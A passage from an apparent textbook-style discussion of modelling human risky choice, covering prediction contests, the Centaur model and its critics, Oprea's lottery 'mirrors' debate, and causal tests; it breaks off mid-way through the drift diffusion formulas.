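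Both black boxes predicted better than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups of subjects, using tenfold cross-validation within each group. Their advantage was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

The researchers then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 means the method predicted the new group as well as the best method fitted to it. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. If a new group of subjects comes from the same source as the first 44, each range has at least an 81% chance of containing that group's score. This is below 90% because the 44 groups are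 only a sample.

The two ranges overlap, and the random forest often transferred well. But some of its failures were bad, and its error was rarely much lower than prospect theory's.

The black boxes' trouble seems to come mainly from new lotteries, not new people. Andrews and colleagues found that it can't be fully explained by black boxes being so flexible that they learn the peculiarities of one group. One of the papers covered people in 30 countries, 29 of which used the same 27 lotteries, while the other used 23 of those. When the researchers moved between these countries only, the ranges of raw error were practically the same for all the methods. Prospect theory is also very flexible, with a restrictiveness of 0.29.

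An example based on one in their paper shows why. Suppose one group values a 50% chance of winning $10 at $3. Expected utility fits this exactly if utility is about *x*^0.58. A decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery fits it too. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Then suppose a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.87, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery pays at least $10.

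Expected utility succeeds here because it specifies how the values of different lotteries are related. A black box has to learn that relation from examples, and a single experiment may contain few. The gap between the methods narrowed when Andrews and colleagues fitted them to three groups at a time, so a modeller with data from many kinds of lottery has less reason to avoid black boxes. The researchers used the black boxes' default settings. Tuning them by cross-validation within each group made the transfer to other groups worse.

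### Choice-prediction competitions

A competition prevents modellers from revising their models after seeing the test data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes one called CPC18. Entrants received people's choices in 210 problems and had to predict the choice rates in 60 new ones. Participants faced each problem repeatedly, with feedback on some of the trials, and in some problems they didn't know the probabilities. Twenty teams submitted models by the deadline, and the organisers published the new problems and their results only afterwards.

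The organisers scored each model by its "equivalent number of observations", the number of people whose average answer would be as accurate as the model's prediction. If individual answers vary around the true average with variance *S*², the average of *n* people's answers has an expected squared error of *S*²/*n*. A model with a squared error of *M* therefore has an equivalent number of observations of *S*²/*M*. For example, if *S*² is 0.12 and the model typically misses the true choice rate by 10 percentage points, *M* is 0.01 and the model is as accurate as the average of 12 people's answers.

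| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, combining machine learning with behavioural theory | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry with theory alone | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry with no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, but the entry without theory predicted significantly worse than the winner.

Both leading entries drew on a model called BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". In this model, people start with an estimate of a lottery's average return and adjust it by imagining a few possible outcomes, and several tendencies, such as pessimism, bias what they imagine. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) explains that BEAST does not use the weighting curves of prospect theory. The winning team gave a machine-learning algorithm 13 features based on BEAST's assumptions,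 along with BEAST's prediction for each problem. The algorithm did worse without either the features or the predictions. Its final predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with those of BEAST alone, so machine learning mostly made small corrections to the theory.

The competition is weaker evidence about other theories, because the organisers had published BEAST and a hybrid built on it as baselines, and all seven hybrid entries used BEAST or a close variant. Plonsky and colleagues therefore ran a further comparison on problems where people knew the chances and hadn't yet received feedback. BEAST predicted choices about as well as the average choices of 15 people would, and the best version of prospect theory about as well as the average of 7. This comparison also favoured BEAST, because its parameters had been estimated from a larger set of problems.

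BEAST allows for subjects who misunderstand or disbelieve the description of a lottery, whereas most theorists of risky choice assume that subjects understand and believe it. If this is why BEAST predicts better, some of the decision weights that modellers fit to risky choices may reflect doubt about the stated odds rather than an attitude to risk. The competition can't establish this, because BEAST differs from prospect theory in many other ways.

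*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the later journal version, reports that a theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory predicts poorly on its own. Plonsky and colleagues report that the winning hybrid has also beaten deep-learning models on large datasets and predicted well across experiments.

### A large dataset can teach a model its own noise

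The choices13k dataset, one of the largest collections of risky choices, contains online choices for about 13,000 pairs of gambles. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes how researchers used machine learning on a large dataset of this kind to develop a new theory. In that theory, people mix several older strategies, and the mixture depends on features of the gamble, such as its largest prize.

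In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on choices13k with models trained on other data. They found systematic differences and traced them to pairs in which one gamble was clearly better, for example an even chance of $12 against an even chance of $10. No attitude to risk can justify taking the worse gamble in such a pair. In choices13k, people's choices between these gambles were consistently closer to fifty-fifty than in the other data.

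Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online subjects were making noisier decisions, which would pull their choices towards fifty-fifty. They added this kind of noise to a neural network trained on laboratory choices. The network then predicted choices13k better than any other model that hadn't been trained on choices13k. This result supports their explanation, but it doesn't show whether the noise came from inattention, misunderstanding or something else about the online task.

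Held-out choices from choices13k would not have exposed the problem, because they contain the same noise as the choices used for training. A network that had learned to predict that people would take the worse gamble would have been right about the held-out choices too. It would be a mistake, though, to treat its predictions as a description of how people in general feel about risk.

### Centaur

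Good prediction doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the method that predicted behaviour best inferred rewards that were almost useless. The same issue is central to a dispute about Centaur, an AI model that predicts human choices in many different experiments.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into words, including the instructions and everything each person saw and did. The transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the transcripts, continuing its training so that it would predict each person's next response. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of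 its size.

Centaur's tests covered most of the levels of difficulty described above. Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the people in each experiment, then also tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in the training data. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to what people did, calculated from the average log scores they report.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
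|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-stage task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options, not two | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the specialised model did in all but one of the experiments that had one. It also predicted people's answers to logical reasoning questions better than plain Llama, although its training data included no problems of that kind. When Centaur made a series of choices without human choices to follow, its results resembled people's in several ways. In the two-stage task, for instance, some simulated runs looked like planning, some like model-free learning and some like a mixture.

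The specialised models had two disadvantages. First, each used a single set of parameters for everyone, so prospect theory couldn't adapt to an unusually cautious person, whereas Centaur had that person's earlier choices as input. Second, in the tests on new experiments, their parameters came from a different experiment. For example, the two-stage test with a new story used Feher da Silva and Hare's magic carpets, but the cognitive model's parameters came from people who had seen a spaceship story. Feher da Silva and Hare had found much more planning among their subjects than among Kool's, so some of the cognitive model's error may be due to parameters that didn't suit the new group.

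### What Centaur's predictions rely on

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses a task's instructions at all. They changed its input in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best. One version left out the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw and did. Another replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. The last removed everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

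Without instructions or with the misleading order, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions. They also report that it did significantly better with the original input than with any altered version, so it made some use of what they had removed.

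The result with key presses alone is the most informative, because it shows how well choices can be predicted from habits in a person's responses. If people repeat their last key press 80% of the time, a model that uses only this habit will give their choices a typical probability of 61%, which is higher than the specialised models' 57%. The result with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence. Centaur was meant to predict people's choices, and the record after the instruction showed a person who kept pressing other keys, so a good predictor would have learned to ignore the instruction.

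Xie and Zhu reach a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They report that Centaur beats specialised models even when its input describes no task, but does worse than them on some other tasks when the history of choices is removed. Binz and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this. In choices13k and in an experiment on earlier and later payments, Centaur scored well above the estimated noise ceiling, which was possible because its input included each person's other answers. When the researchers had it predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialised models, at about half the ceiling.

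Centaur's success therefore doesn't show that it has captured what a person values. A record of past purchases may be enough to predict that the ticket buyer will buy again tomorrow, even if the model has captured nothing about prizes, chances or risk.

### Whether Centaur explains anything

*Centaur: A model without a theory* raises three objections. Binz and colleagues didn't test Centaur severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. Centaur also lacks the basic limits of the human mind, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. And even if it behaved like a person after such changes, it isn't clear what psychologists would learn. Tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reported in *Science* (O'Grady, 2025), illustrate the second objection. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could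 give reaction times of one millisecond.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur could learn to predict people who remember long lists better than short ones as easily as it predicts real people. No serious theory of memory allows such people, so they conclude that Centaur's success reveals little about how real memory works. They add that many of the original experiments used pictures or timed responses. Nobody had tested people on the written versions that Centaur read, so nobody knew whether people would behave the same way in both.

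*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), a reply that describes the problem as one of underdetermination, argues that many different internal processes can produce the same responses, so accurate prediction can't show that Centaur works as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues told other language models how the two-stage task was structured but didn't train them on it. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. Non-significant differences don't prove that the models were equally good, and the comparison covers only one task. But if systems with such different training can fit the same choices, the fit is weak evidence for any particular account of how people make them.

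Binz and colleagues claim less than some of these objections imply. They call Centaur a step towards a theory and propose using it as a tool, for example to try out an experiment before recruiting people. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies the approach to how people understand computer programs, and suggests that predictive models could lead to better explanatory ones.

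### Using a good predictor to find a theory

Binz and colleagues give an example of how this might happen. In an earlier experiment, people had seen four experts' positive or negative ratings of two products and chosen between them. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers gave written records of the experiment to DeepSeek-R1, an AI reasoning model, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

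The researchers turned this suggestion into a formula. It fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, with an AIC of 181.7 (lower is better), but Centaur's AIC was 72.5. They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions were better than the formula's by the widest margin. In all ten, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was rated positively by a more reliable expert.

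The strict rule was therefore wrong, because people sometimes gave weight to reliability even without a tie. The researchers replaced it with a mixture. If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the experts' ratings of a product, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, its value is

σ·(*x*₁ + *x*₂/2 + *x*₃/4 + *x*₄/8) + (1 − σ)·(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄).

The first bracket gives the most weight to the most reliable expert, the second counts positive ratings, and σ sets the balance between them. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, and the second, third and fourth like product B. B has three positive ratings to A's two, but A scores 1.125 in the first bracket and B only 0.875. The formula therefore gives A the higher total if σ is above 0.8. With a softmax choice rule, the new model had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and anyone can read its assumptions.

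Centaur was useful here because it let the researchers see that the remaining errors were predictable and which choices to look at. But they scored the new formula on the same people whose choices had led them to write it. Its close fit is therefore accommodation, and a fair test would need choices by other people.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules rather than weighing up all the ratings. Their formula can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If σ is 0.9, the formula gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Someone who used neither rule but added up the ratings with those weights would make exactly the same choices. The researchers rejected a weighing strategy that used the experts' stated accuracies as weights, but people may have trusted the best expert more than those accuracies warranted.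 Testing the two explanations on more choices between products like these could not separate them, however accurate their predictions were.

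## Design a task that tells a preference from a mistake

More choices between products could not show whether people combined two simple rules or weighed up all four experts. A modeller facing this problem has to find a different situation in which the rival explanations predict different choices, and write down the predictions before anyone takes part. After seeing the results, a modeller can too easily decide that a favourite explanation predicted them all along, or pick the analysis that supports it.

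The buyer who pays $4 for a 10% chance of $25 might like risk, or might overpay because the ticket is hard to value. If difficulty is the reason, they should also overpay for a riskless payment that is equally hard to value, whereas a taste for risk gives them no reason to. Oprea built an experiment around this difference, and the dispute that followed shows that such a test has to rule out many other explanations.

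### Lotteries with the risk taken out

Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes under two payment rules. In a lottery, the person gets the contents of one box, which a computer picks at random. In what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the person gets the total in all the boxes divided by 100. The ticket's ten boxes of $25 add up to $250, so its mirror pays $2.50 for certain. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value the mirror at exactly $2.50.

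With a mirror, we can therefore separate wants from errors because we assume that people want more money. A theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Shah and colleagues did something similar when they learned people's biases from tasks with known goals. Both methods are limited because errors in one task are evidence about another task only if people approach the two in the same way.

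The table lists four reasons why people might value the ticket at more than $2.50, and what each one predicts for the mirror.

| Why people overvalue the ticket | Predicted value of the mirror |
|---|---|
| They like risk, or give small chances too much weight | $2.50 |
| Valuing 100 boxes takes effort, so they use a shortcut | More than $2.50 |
| They like risk, and mistake the mirror for a lottery | More than $2.50 |
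| They answer at random | More than $2.50 |

Oprea wanted to tell the first two explanations apart. Most of the later debate has been about the last two, which predict the same result as a shortcut would.

In the main experiment, 184 online subjects valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. A random half saw the lotteries first. Each price list compared the boxes with sure amounts rising in $1 steps, and the row where a person switched gave their value for the boxes. Another 489 people took part in variants of the experiment.

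Eight of the lotteries tested the fourfold pattern of seeking and avoiding risk, which was on average 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Two more tasks tested loss aversion by offering a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. The possible loss was $10 in one task and $15 in the other. The mirror of an even chance to win $15 or lose $10 pays a certain $2.50, so anyone who refuses it gives up $2.50. Loss aversion was still about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

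People who misvalued the mirrors also tended to value lotteries as prospect theory predicts (correlation 0.62). A pure taste for risk would produce the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of subjects showed this. For 59%, the pattern was clear in mirrors and no stronger in lotteries.

Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat that behaviour as evidence of what people want. People may still have attitudes to risk, but on this view the prices they put on lotteries do not reliably reveal them.

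Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, because describing the lotteries with four boxes instead of 100 hardly changed the results. Oprea suspects that people avoid the effort of even setting up the problem. Among students playing for five times as much money, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, and the mirrors showed it 82% as strongly as the lotteries. For loss aversion, the figure fell to 54%. Replacing the price lists with another standard method of answering changed the values people gave about four times as much as removing the risk did.

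### Did people understand the boxes?

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, by Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu, attributes Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Subjects answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery that paid $16 or nothing before valuing the lotteries, and the same four questions about its mirror before valuing the mirrors. The 75% of subjects mentioned earlier as making errors are those who got at least one of these questions wrong at the first attempt.

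Simonsohn described the re-analysis on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. About 21% of the subjects valued a better prospect below a worse one, for instance by putting a lower price on a 90% chance of $25 than on a 10% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Of the quarter of subjects who made no errors on the questions, 12.4% still gave such answers. At the median, that quarter valued the mirrors at or near their average return and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

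Some people may have thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, and random answers can look like distorted probabilities.

Careless answers could also explain why the same people departed from average returns in both tasks. Suppose careful people value the $25 ticket at $4.50 and its mirror at $2.50, while careless people pick a random amount from $0 to $25 for each. Over many answers, careful people overvalue the lottery by $2 on average and value the mirror correctly. Careless people average $12.50 on both, which is $10 too high. The errors on the two tasks are then perfectly correlated across people, even though no careful person has misvalued a mirror.

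Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the new result depends on using the median. Among the people who made no errors, the mean value of every mirror still departed from the average return in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three-quarters of their individual departures were in that direction.

The median valuation can be correct even when the mean is too high. Suppose 60 people out of 100 correctly value the ticket's mirror at $2.50, 30 value it at $6.50 and 10 at $1.50. The median is $2.50 because most people gave the correct answer, but the mean is $3.60 because most of the errors were too high.

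But errors that lean in one direction are only weak evidence that people are doing more than guessing. If people answered at random, with every amount between nothing and the full prize equally likely, 90% of the answers for the $25 ticket would be above $2.50. With the same random answers, 82.5% of the errors over the eight lotteries that tested the fourfold pattern would be in the direction prospect theory predicts.

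Oprea would accept much of this, because careless answers are among the shortcuts that the mirrors were supposed to detect. Both sides agree that such answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, but they disagree about how much of the older experiments' results carelessness explains. Oprea's data can be used to answer that only if the subjects were about as careless as those in earlier studies. However, 21% of them valued a better prospect below a worse one, which suggests that they were much more careless.

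Oprea also denies that the questions measured confusion. They were meant to teach people the payment rule, so anyone who answered wrongly received feedback and had to try again. The share of people making errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half as the questions went on. Only 46% of the wrong answers about mirrors were consistent with mistaking the mirror for a lottery, and just 10% of subjects gave such an answer to all three questions that could reveal this mistake. When Oprea excluded only the people who made errors of this kind, even the median mirror value followed prospect theory.

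According to Oprea, most of the other errors came from people who were not trying very hard, and those are the people most likely to use shortcuts. If so, excluding everyone who made an error removes both the confused people and the people whose shortcuts the experiment was looking for, so we can't tell which group had produced the pattern that disappeared at the median.

The correlation between mirrors and lotteries is a better argument for Oprea. If careless answers alone produced it, it should be weaker among people who answered all the questions correctly, but it was about as strong. The argument is not conclusive, because that group probably still included some careless people. One in eight of its members valued a better prospect below a worse one.

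### What would follow if the result held up

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people can value riskless things much as they value lotteries, but rejects Oprea's conclusion from it. Wakker argues that the first row of the table of predictions is wrong about prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to, and did not think that people distort values only when chance is involved. Similar distortions in mirrors would therefore support the theory, and complexity would help to explain the distortions rather than replace them.

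Wakker adds that Kahneman and Tversky never presented these distortions as rational. In 1979 they wrote that departures from expected utility must have unacceptable consequences. Wakker therefore thinks Oprea's claim that the patterns are not "true risk preferences" is not new if "preferences" means what is good for a person, and is false if it means patterns in choice, as economists usually intend. Oprea says in *Reply to Data Colada* that the mirrors support one of two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory, that it describes shortcuts rather than tastes, and were never meant to refute the theory.

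Oprea and Wakker disagree less than they appear to about how to model a person's values, since both would put distorted probabilities in the planner rather than among the person's wants. Wakker cites a method published in 2001 that uses prospect theory to estimate the distortions and remove them, to get closer to what people want. But if Oprea's subjects thought they were valuing lotteries, their answers to the mirrors are not evidence that the distortions are mistakes.

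### Choices between two options

Simonsohn recommends a simpler question, such as whether someone would prefer $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25. Random answers can push an average price above $2.50, but here they only pull the share choosing the lottery towards one half and cannot push it above that.

Wu used choices of this kind to compare lotteries with mirrors. Data Colada reports that only about half of the subjects took the lottery with a 10% chance of winning, but even fewer took lotteries with a high chance. With mirrors, there was no such difference. Random clicking would also produce a share of one half, so that share alone doesn't show that people like long shots. But random clicking can't explain why people treated likely and unlikely prizes differently in lotteries but not in mirrors.

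Oprea cites contrary evidence from an experiment by the economist Ferdinand Vieider, in which people's choices between two options were nearly the same for mirrors as for lotteries. Vieider's subjects rarely preferred a worse prospect to a better one, so confusion is a less likely explanation for their choices.

The American Economic Review published Oprea's original paper in December 2024. Banki and colleagues released their comment in February 2025, and Wu (2025) announced a revised version that July in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*. Oprea promised to reply more fully once a journal had published the comment. Neither the comment nor the reply seems to have been published in a journal, and a paper from March 2026 still lists both as working papers.

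### Three tests of the same choices

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares Oprea's method with two others in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. It calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of what the chooser wants and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because guessing may be sensible for someone who wants to save effort, even though a helper with more time could find a better option.

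An analyst who can identify improvable choices can set them aside and use the rest to infer what the person wants. Bernheim and colleagues think wrongly discarding a sound choice is worse than missing a bad one, because another test may catch the bad one.

The 999 people in the main experiment each made 20 choices, some risky and some riskless. In the basic risky task, they chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 more than the lottery's average return in half the choices and $1 less in the other half. Someone who was neutral about risk, or who clicked at random, would therefore take the sure amount half the time. People took it about three-quarters of the time.

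Other risky tasks multiplied the chances of both prizes by 0.2. For example, a choice between $25 for certain and an 80% chance of $30 became a choice between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. In expected utility theory, multiplying both chances by the same number cannot change which option is better. Yet people took the safer option about 15 percentage points less often when the chances were lower, which economists call the common ratio effect.

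The riskless tasks replaced each lottery with its average return, written as a calculation. Instead of an 80% chance of $30, for instance, people saw 0.8 × $30, which is $24 for certain. As before, the plain amount was the better option half the time.

Bernheim and colleagues then used three methods to test whether people's caution was improvable.

| Method | What they found | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
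| Ask people to state the chance and size of each payment | The sure amount won 75% of choices when people answered correctly and 67% when they did not | Misunderstanding doesn't explain caution |
| Ask how confident people are in their choice, from 0 to 100 | People took the safe option 78% of the time when their confidence was at least 50, and 43% when it was lower | Taking the risk is improvable |
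| Look for the same pattern in riskless tasks | People took the plain amount 64% of the time, although it was better only half the time | Caution is improvable |

The methods conflict in the same way on the common ratio effect. The effect was stronger among people who understood the options, and it reversed among people with low confidence, who chose the safer option more often when both prizes were uncertain. But an equivalent effect of 14 points appeared in the riskless tasks, where it could only be an error.

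### Why the tests conflict

Each riskless task has a correct answer, so Bernheim and colleagues could count how many errors the comprehension check missed. People chose the larger payment 97% of the time when they had described both options correctly and 65% of the time when they had not. The check is informative, but about a quarter of wrong choices came from people whose descriptions were perfect. These people tended to avoid options that needed a calculation, perhaps because they didn't trust their own arithmetic. A lottery is harder to evaluate than a fixed payment, so the check probably misses even more errors with lotteries.

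Confidence ratings can mislead because people can be sure they made the right decision but unsure how it will turn out. In a second experiment, 600 people rated eight possible reasons for their lack of complete confidence. For half of the risky choices they explained, the top reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. Only 22% of these choices had a top reason suggesting that the person might have chosen badly, such as not having thought carefully about what they wanted, compared with 52% of riskless choices. With a more precisely worded question about confidence, the figure for risky choices rose to 38%, so most low ratings still did not mean that people doubted their decision.

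The third reason the riskless tasks mislead is that many people thought they involved risk. In the main experiment, some people described the options before making each choice and others only after making all their choices. The table compares these groups with people in later experiments that reminded them when there was no risk. The last two rows show results from Oprea's format, which uses the same picture for both kinds of task and a rule that pays either one random ticket or the average of all the tickets.

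| Version of the experiment | Sure amount, risky tasks | Plain amount, riskless tasks | Common ratio effect, risky | Equivalent effect, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe options after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Describe options before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
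| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

Making it clearer that there was no risk removed most of the caution from the riskless tasks but hardly affected the risky ones. The descriptions people gave before choosing show why. In 12% of the riskless tasks, people described at least one option as risky. When they did so in the basic version, they took the plain amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that there was no risk.

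Oprea had argued that people who got the training questions wrong were making little effort and so used shortcuts in both kinds of task. If that were the reason for caution, people who got every question right should be less cautious about lotteries. But among the 1,200 subjects in the version with Oprea's format, those who got every question right were slightly more cautious, taking the sure amount 81% of the time compared with 75% for everyone else. In the riskless tasks, the same people took the plain amount 49% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have.

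In Oprea's data, people who made more errors on the questions valued lotteries more closely to what prospect theory predicts. Bernheim and colleagues may have found a different result because they asked people for choices rather than prices. Careless answers push prices towards prospect theory's predictions, but they push the share of people choosing the sure amount down towards one half.

Bernheim and colleagues also found that errors on the practice questions in their main experiment predicted later confusion, even though people had received corrections. That is evidence against Oprea's view that such training removes most of the confusion.

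People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In the experiment with a simple reminder, 82% of subjects said they had made calculations in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said so about the risky ones. By contrast, 75% of subjects in Oprea's main experiment said they had used the same or a similar strategy for lotteries and mirrors. They may have used the same shortcuts in both, but people who mistook the mirrors for lotteries would have given the same answer.

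Some of the remaining caution in riskless tasks may come from people's doubts about their arithmetic. In a further experiment with 375 people, when the larger payment came second, people chose it 93% of the time if only the smaller payment needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the larger one did. When the larger payment came first, there was almost no difference.

These results remove one argument that caution about lotteries is a mistake, but they do not show that it is a preference, because a person can understand every payment in a lottery and still choose badly. They are also only indirect evidence about why the ticket buyer overvalues a small chance of a large prize, since the experiments tested caution and the common ratio effect.

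### How to design a better test

A modeller using this method should include misreading and carelessness among the rival explanations from the start, then add tasks that can detect them. For example, the modeller can offer the $25 ticket once against a sure $2 and once against a sure $3. Someone who values the ticket at $2.50 will choose it only over the $2, someone who values it at $4 will choose it both times, and careless people will choose it about half the time in each case. The modeller can then repeat the choices with the mirror and remind a random half of the subjects that it carries no risk. If the reminder brings choices about the mirror closer to its true value, confusion probably caused part of the error.

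Asking people to describe each option before they choose gives more direct evidence of misreading than a quiz at the start, because it shows which task they misread. It may also make them think harder than they normally would, so it is worth having a comparison group that chooses before describing the options.

The riskless task requires a compromise. Using the same picture for both tasks makes them similarly hard to evaluate, but also easier to confuse. Showing a payment as 0.1 × $25 makes the lack of risk more obvious, but sets up part of the calculation that people might otherwise avoid by using a shortcut. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran both versions. Task order can also matter, so they relied on the first half of the session when they used Oprea's format.

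The modeller should decide whom to exclude before seeing the results. In Oprea's data, excluding everyone who made an error on the questions removes 75% of the sample and leaves a median mirror value at or near the correct amount. Excluding only those who repeatedly treated the mirror as a lottery removes about 10%, and the median still follows prospect theory. Without a clear reason to prefer one rule, the modeller should report the result under each.

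The statistic should match the claim. The median can test whether most people value a mirror correctly, and the mean can test whether errors are larger or more common in one direction. A graph of all the answers lets readers check both claims and see whether the errors cluster around particular values or spread out as random answers would.

Mirrors can also test the measurement method, as *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* suggests, because the correct value of a mirror is known. If people cannot use a price list to value a guaranteed $2.50 correctly, the modeller has little reason to trust the same list to measure what they would pay for a lottery.

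This test gives good evidence for an explanation if only that explanation predicted the result, and if the result holds among people who understood the options and across more than one way of answering. If the result depends on a reminder, an exclusion rule or the choice between the mean and the median, the modeller has learned about the experiment but not yet about what people want.

It is still unclear how much of the older evidence for prospect theory comes from careless answers or shortcuts. Wu's and Vieider's experiments gave conflicting results on whether people treat lotteries and mirrors alike when they choose between two options. Nobody has fully explained why errors on mirrors still correlate with distorted lottery values among people who answered all of Oprea's questions correctly.

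Even a perfect experiment with mirrors could not show whether the ticket buyer enjoys the gamble or acts as though a 10% chance were larger than it is. Suppose the buyer pays $4 for the ticket but correctly values its mirror at $2.50. The mirror removes both the gamble and the chance, so either explanation could account for the $1.50 difference.

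## Test the causal claims by intervening

The ticket buyer might pay $4 because they enjoy the gamble or because they give the small chance too much weight. To find out which, a researcher can try to change one part of the process and leave the others alone. Suppose the buyer practises by drawing from the 100 boxes a few hundred times and sees how rarely the $25 comes up. If they had been treating a 10% chance as larger than it is, practice should bring the price they will pay down towards $2.50, the ticket's average payout. If they enjoy the gamble, they should keep paying $4.

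This is an intervention, because the researcher decides who practises. Comparing experienced buyers with new ones would give weaker evidence. People who love gambling are more likely to become experienced buyers, so the experienced group might pay more even if practice lowers the price each person will pay.

### When the rules change

Suppose a shop charges $4 for a ticket on most days and $2 on the last day of each month. For years, one customer has bought a ticket on every $2 day and on no other day. The rule "buys whenever the price is $2" fits this record perfectly and will keep predicting well as long as the shop keeps its pricing. If the shop starts charging $2 every day, the rule predicts that the customer will buy about 30 tickets a month. But the customer may want only one ticket a month and wait for the cheap day to buy it, in which case they will still buy one.

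The economist Jacob Marschak made the general point in 1953 that forecasters can do without a theory of what produces behaviour if nothing in that process will change, but need one to predict the effects of a new policy. Robert Lucas turned this into a criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. People adjust to the policy they expect, so a new policy can destroy the patterns a forecaster relies on. As Rawat and Rust recount, Lucas concluded that economists should predict the effects of new policies from models of preferences and beliefs.

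A summary can still be enough if the past contains the right variation. If the shop had once charged $2 for a whole month, we could answer the question from its own records. Denmark had no such records for its tax on new cars. The economists who inferred Danish drivers' preferences predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Rawat and Rust compare simulations of this kind to crash tests. But a real crash test can break a car in ways its designers didn't expect, while a simulation only works out what the model already implies, so the prediction will not test the model unless Denmark changes the tax.

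### What response times and gaze add

A modeller who can't intervene may still be able to record more than choices. Xing's theory of attention treats an even split of votes as either a near tie or a difference that people failed to notice. Xing looked for extra evidence in an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), reported in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*. The 25 participants saw two lines in each trial and chose the one whose angle was closer to a target they had memorised. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one line was. They also timed each answer and tracked participants' eye movements.

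Across 31,854 trials, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which line was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A modeller would still need many responses to learn much about the difference from response times.

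Drift diffusion, the most widely used model of response times, helps to explain what they can reveal. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. If *v* is the average rate at which evidence favours the better option, *a* is the threshold and the noise is fixed at 1, then

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*)),

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*)·tanh(*av*).

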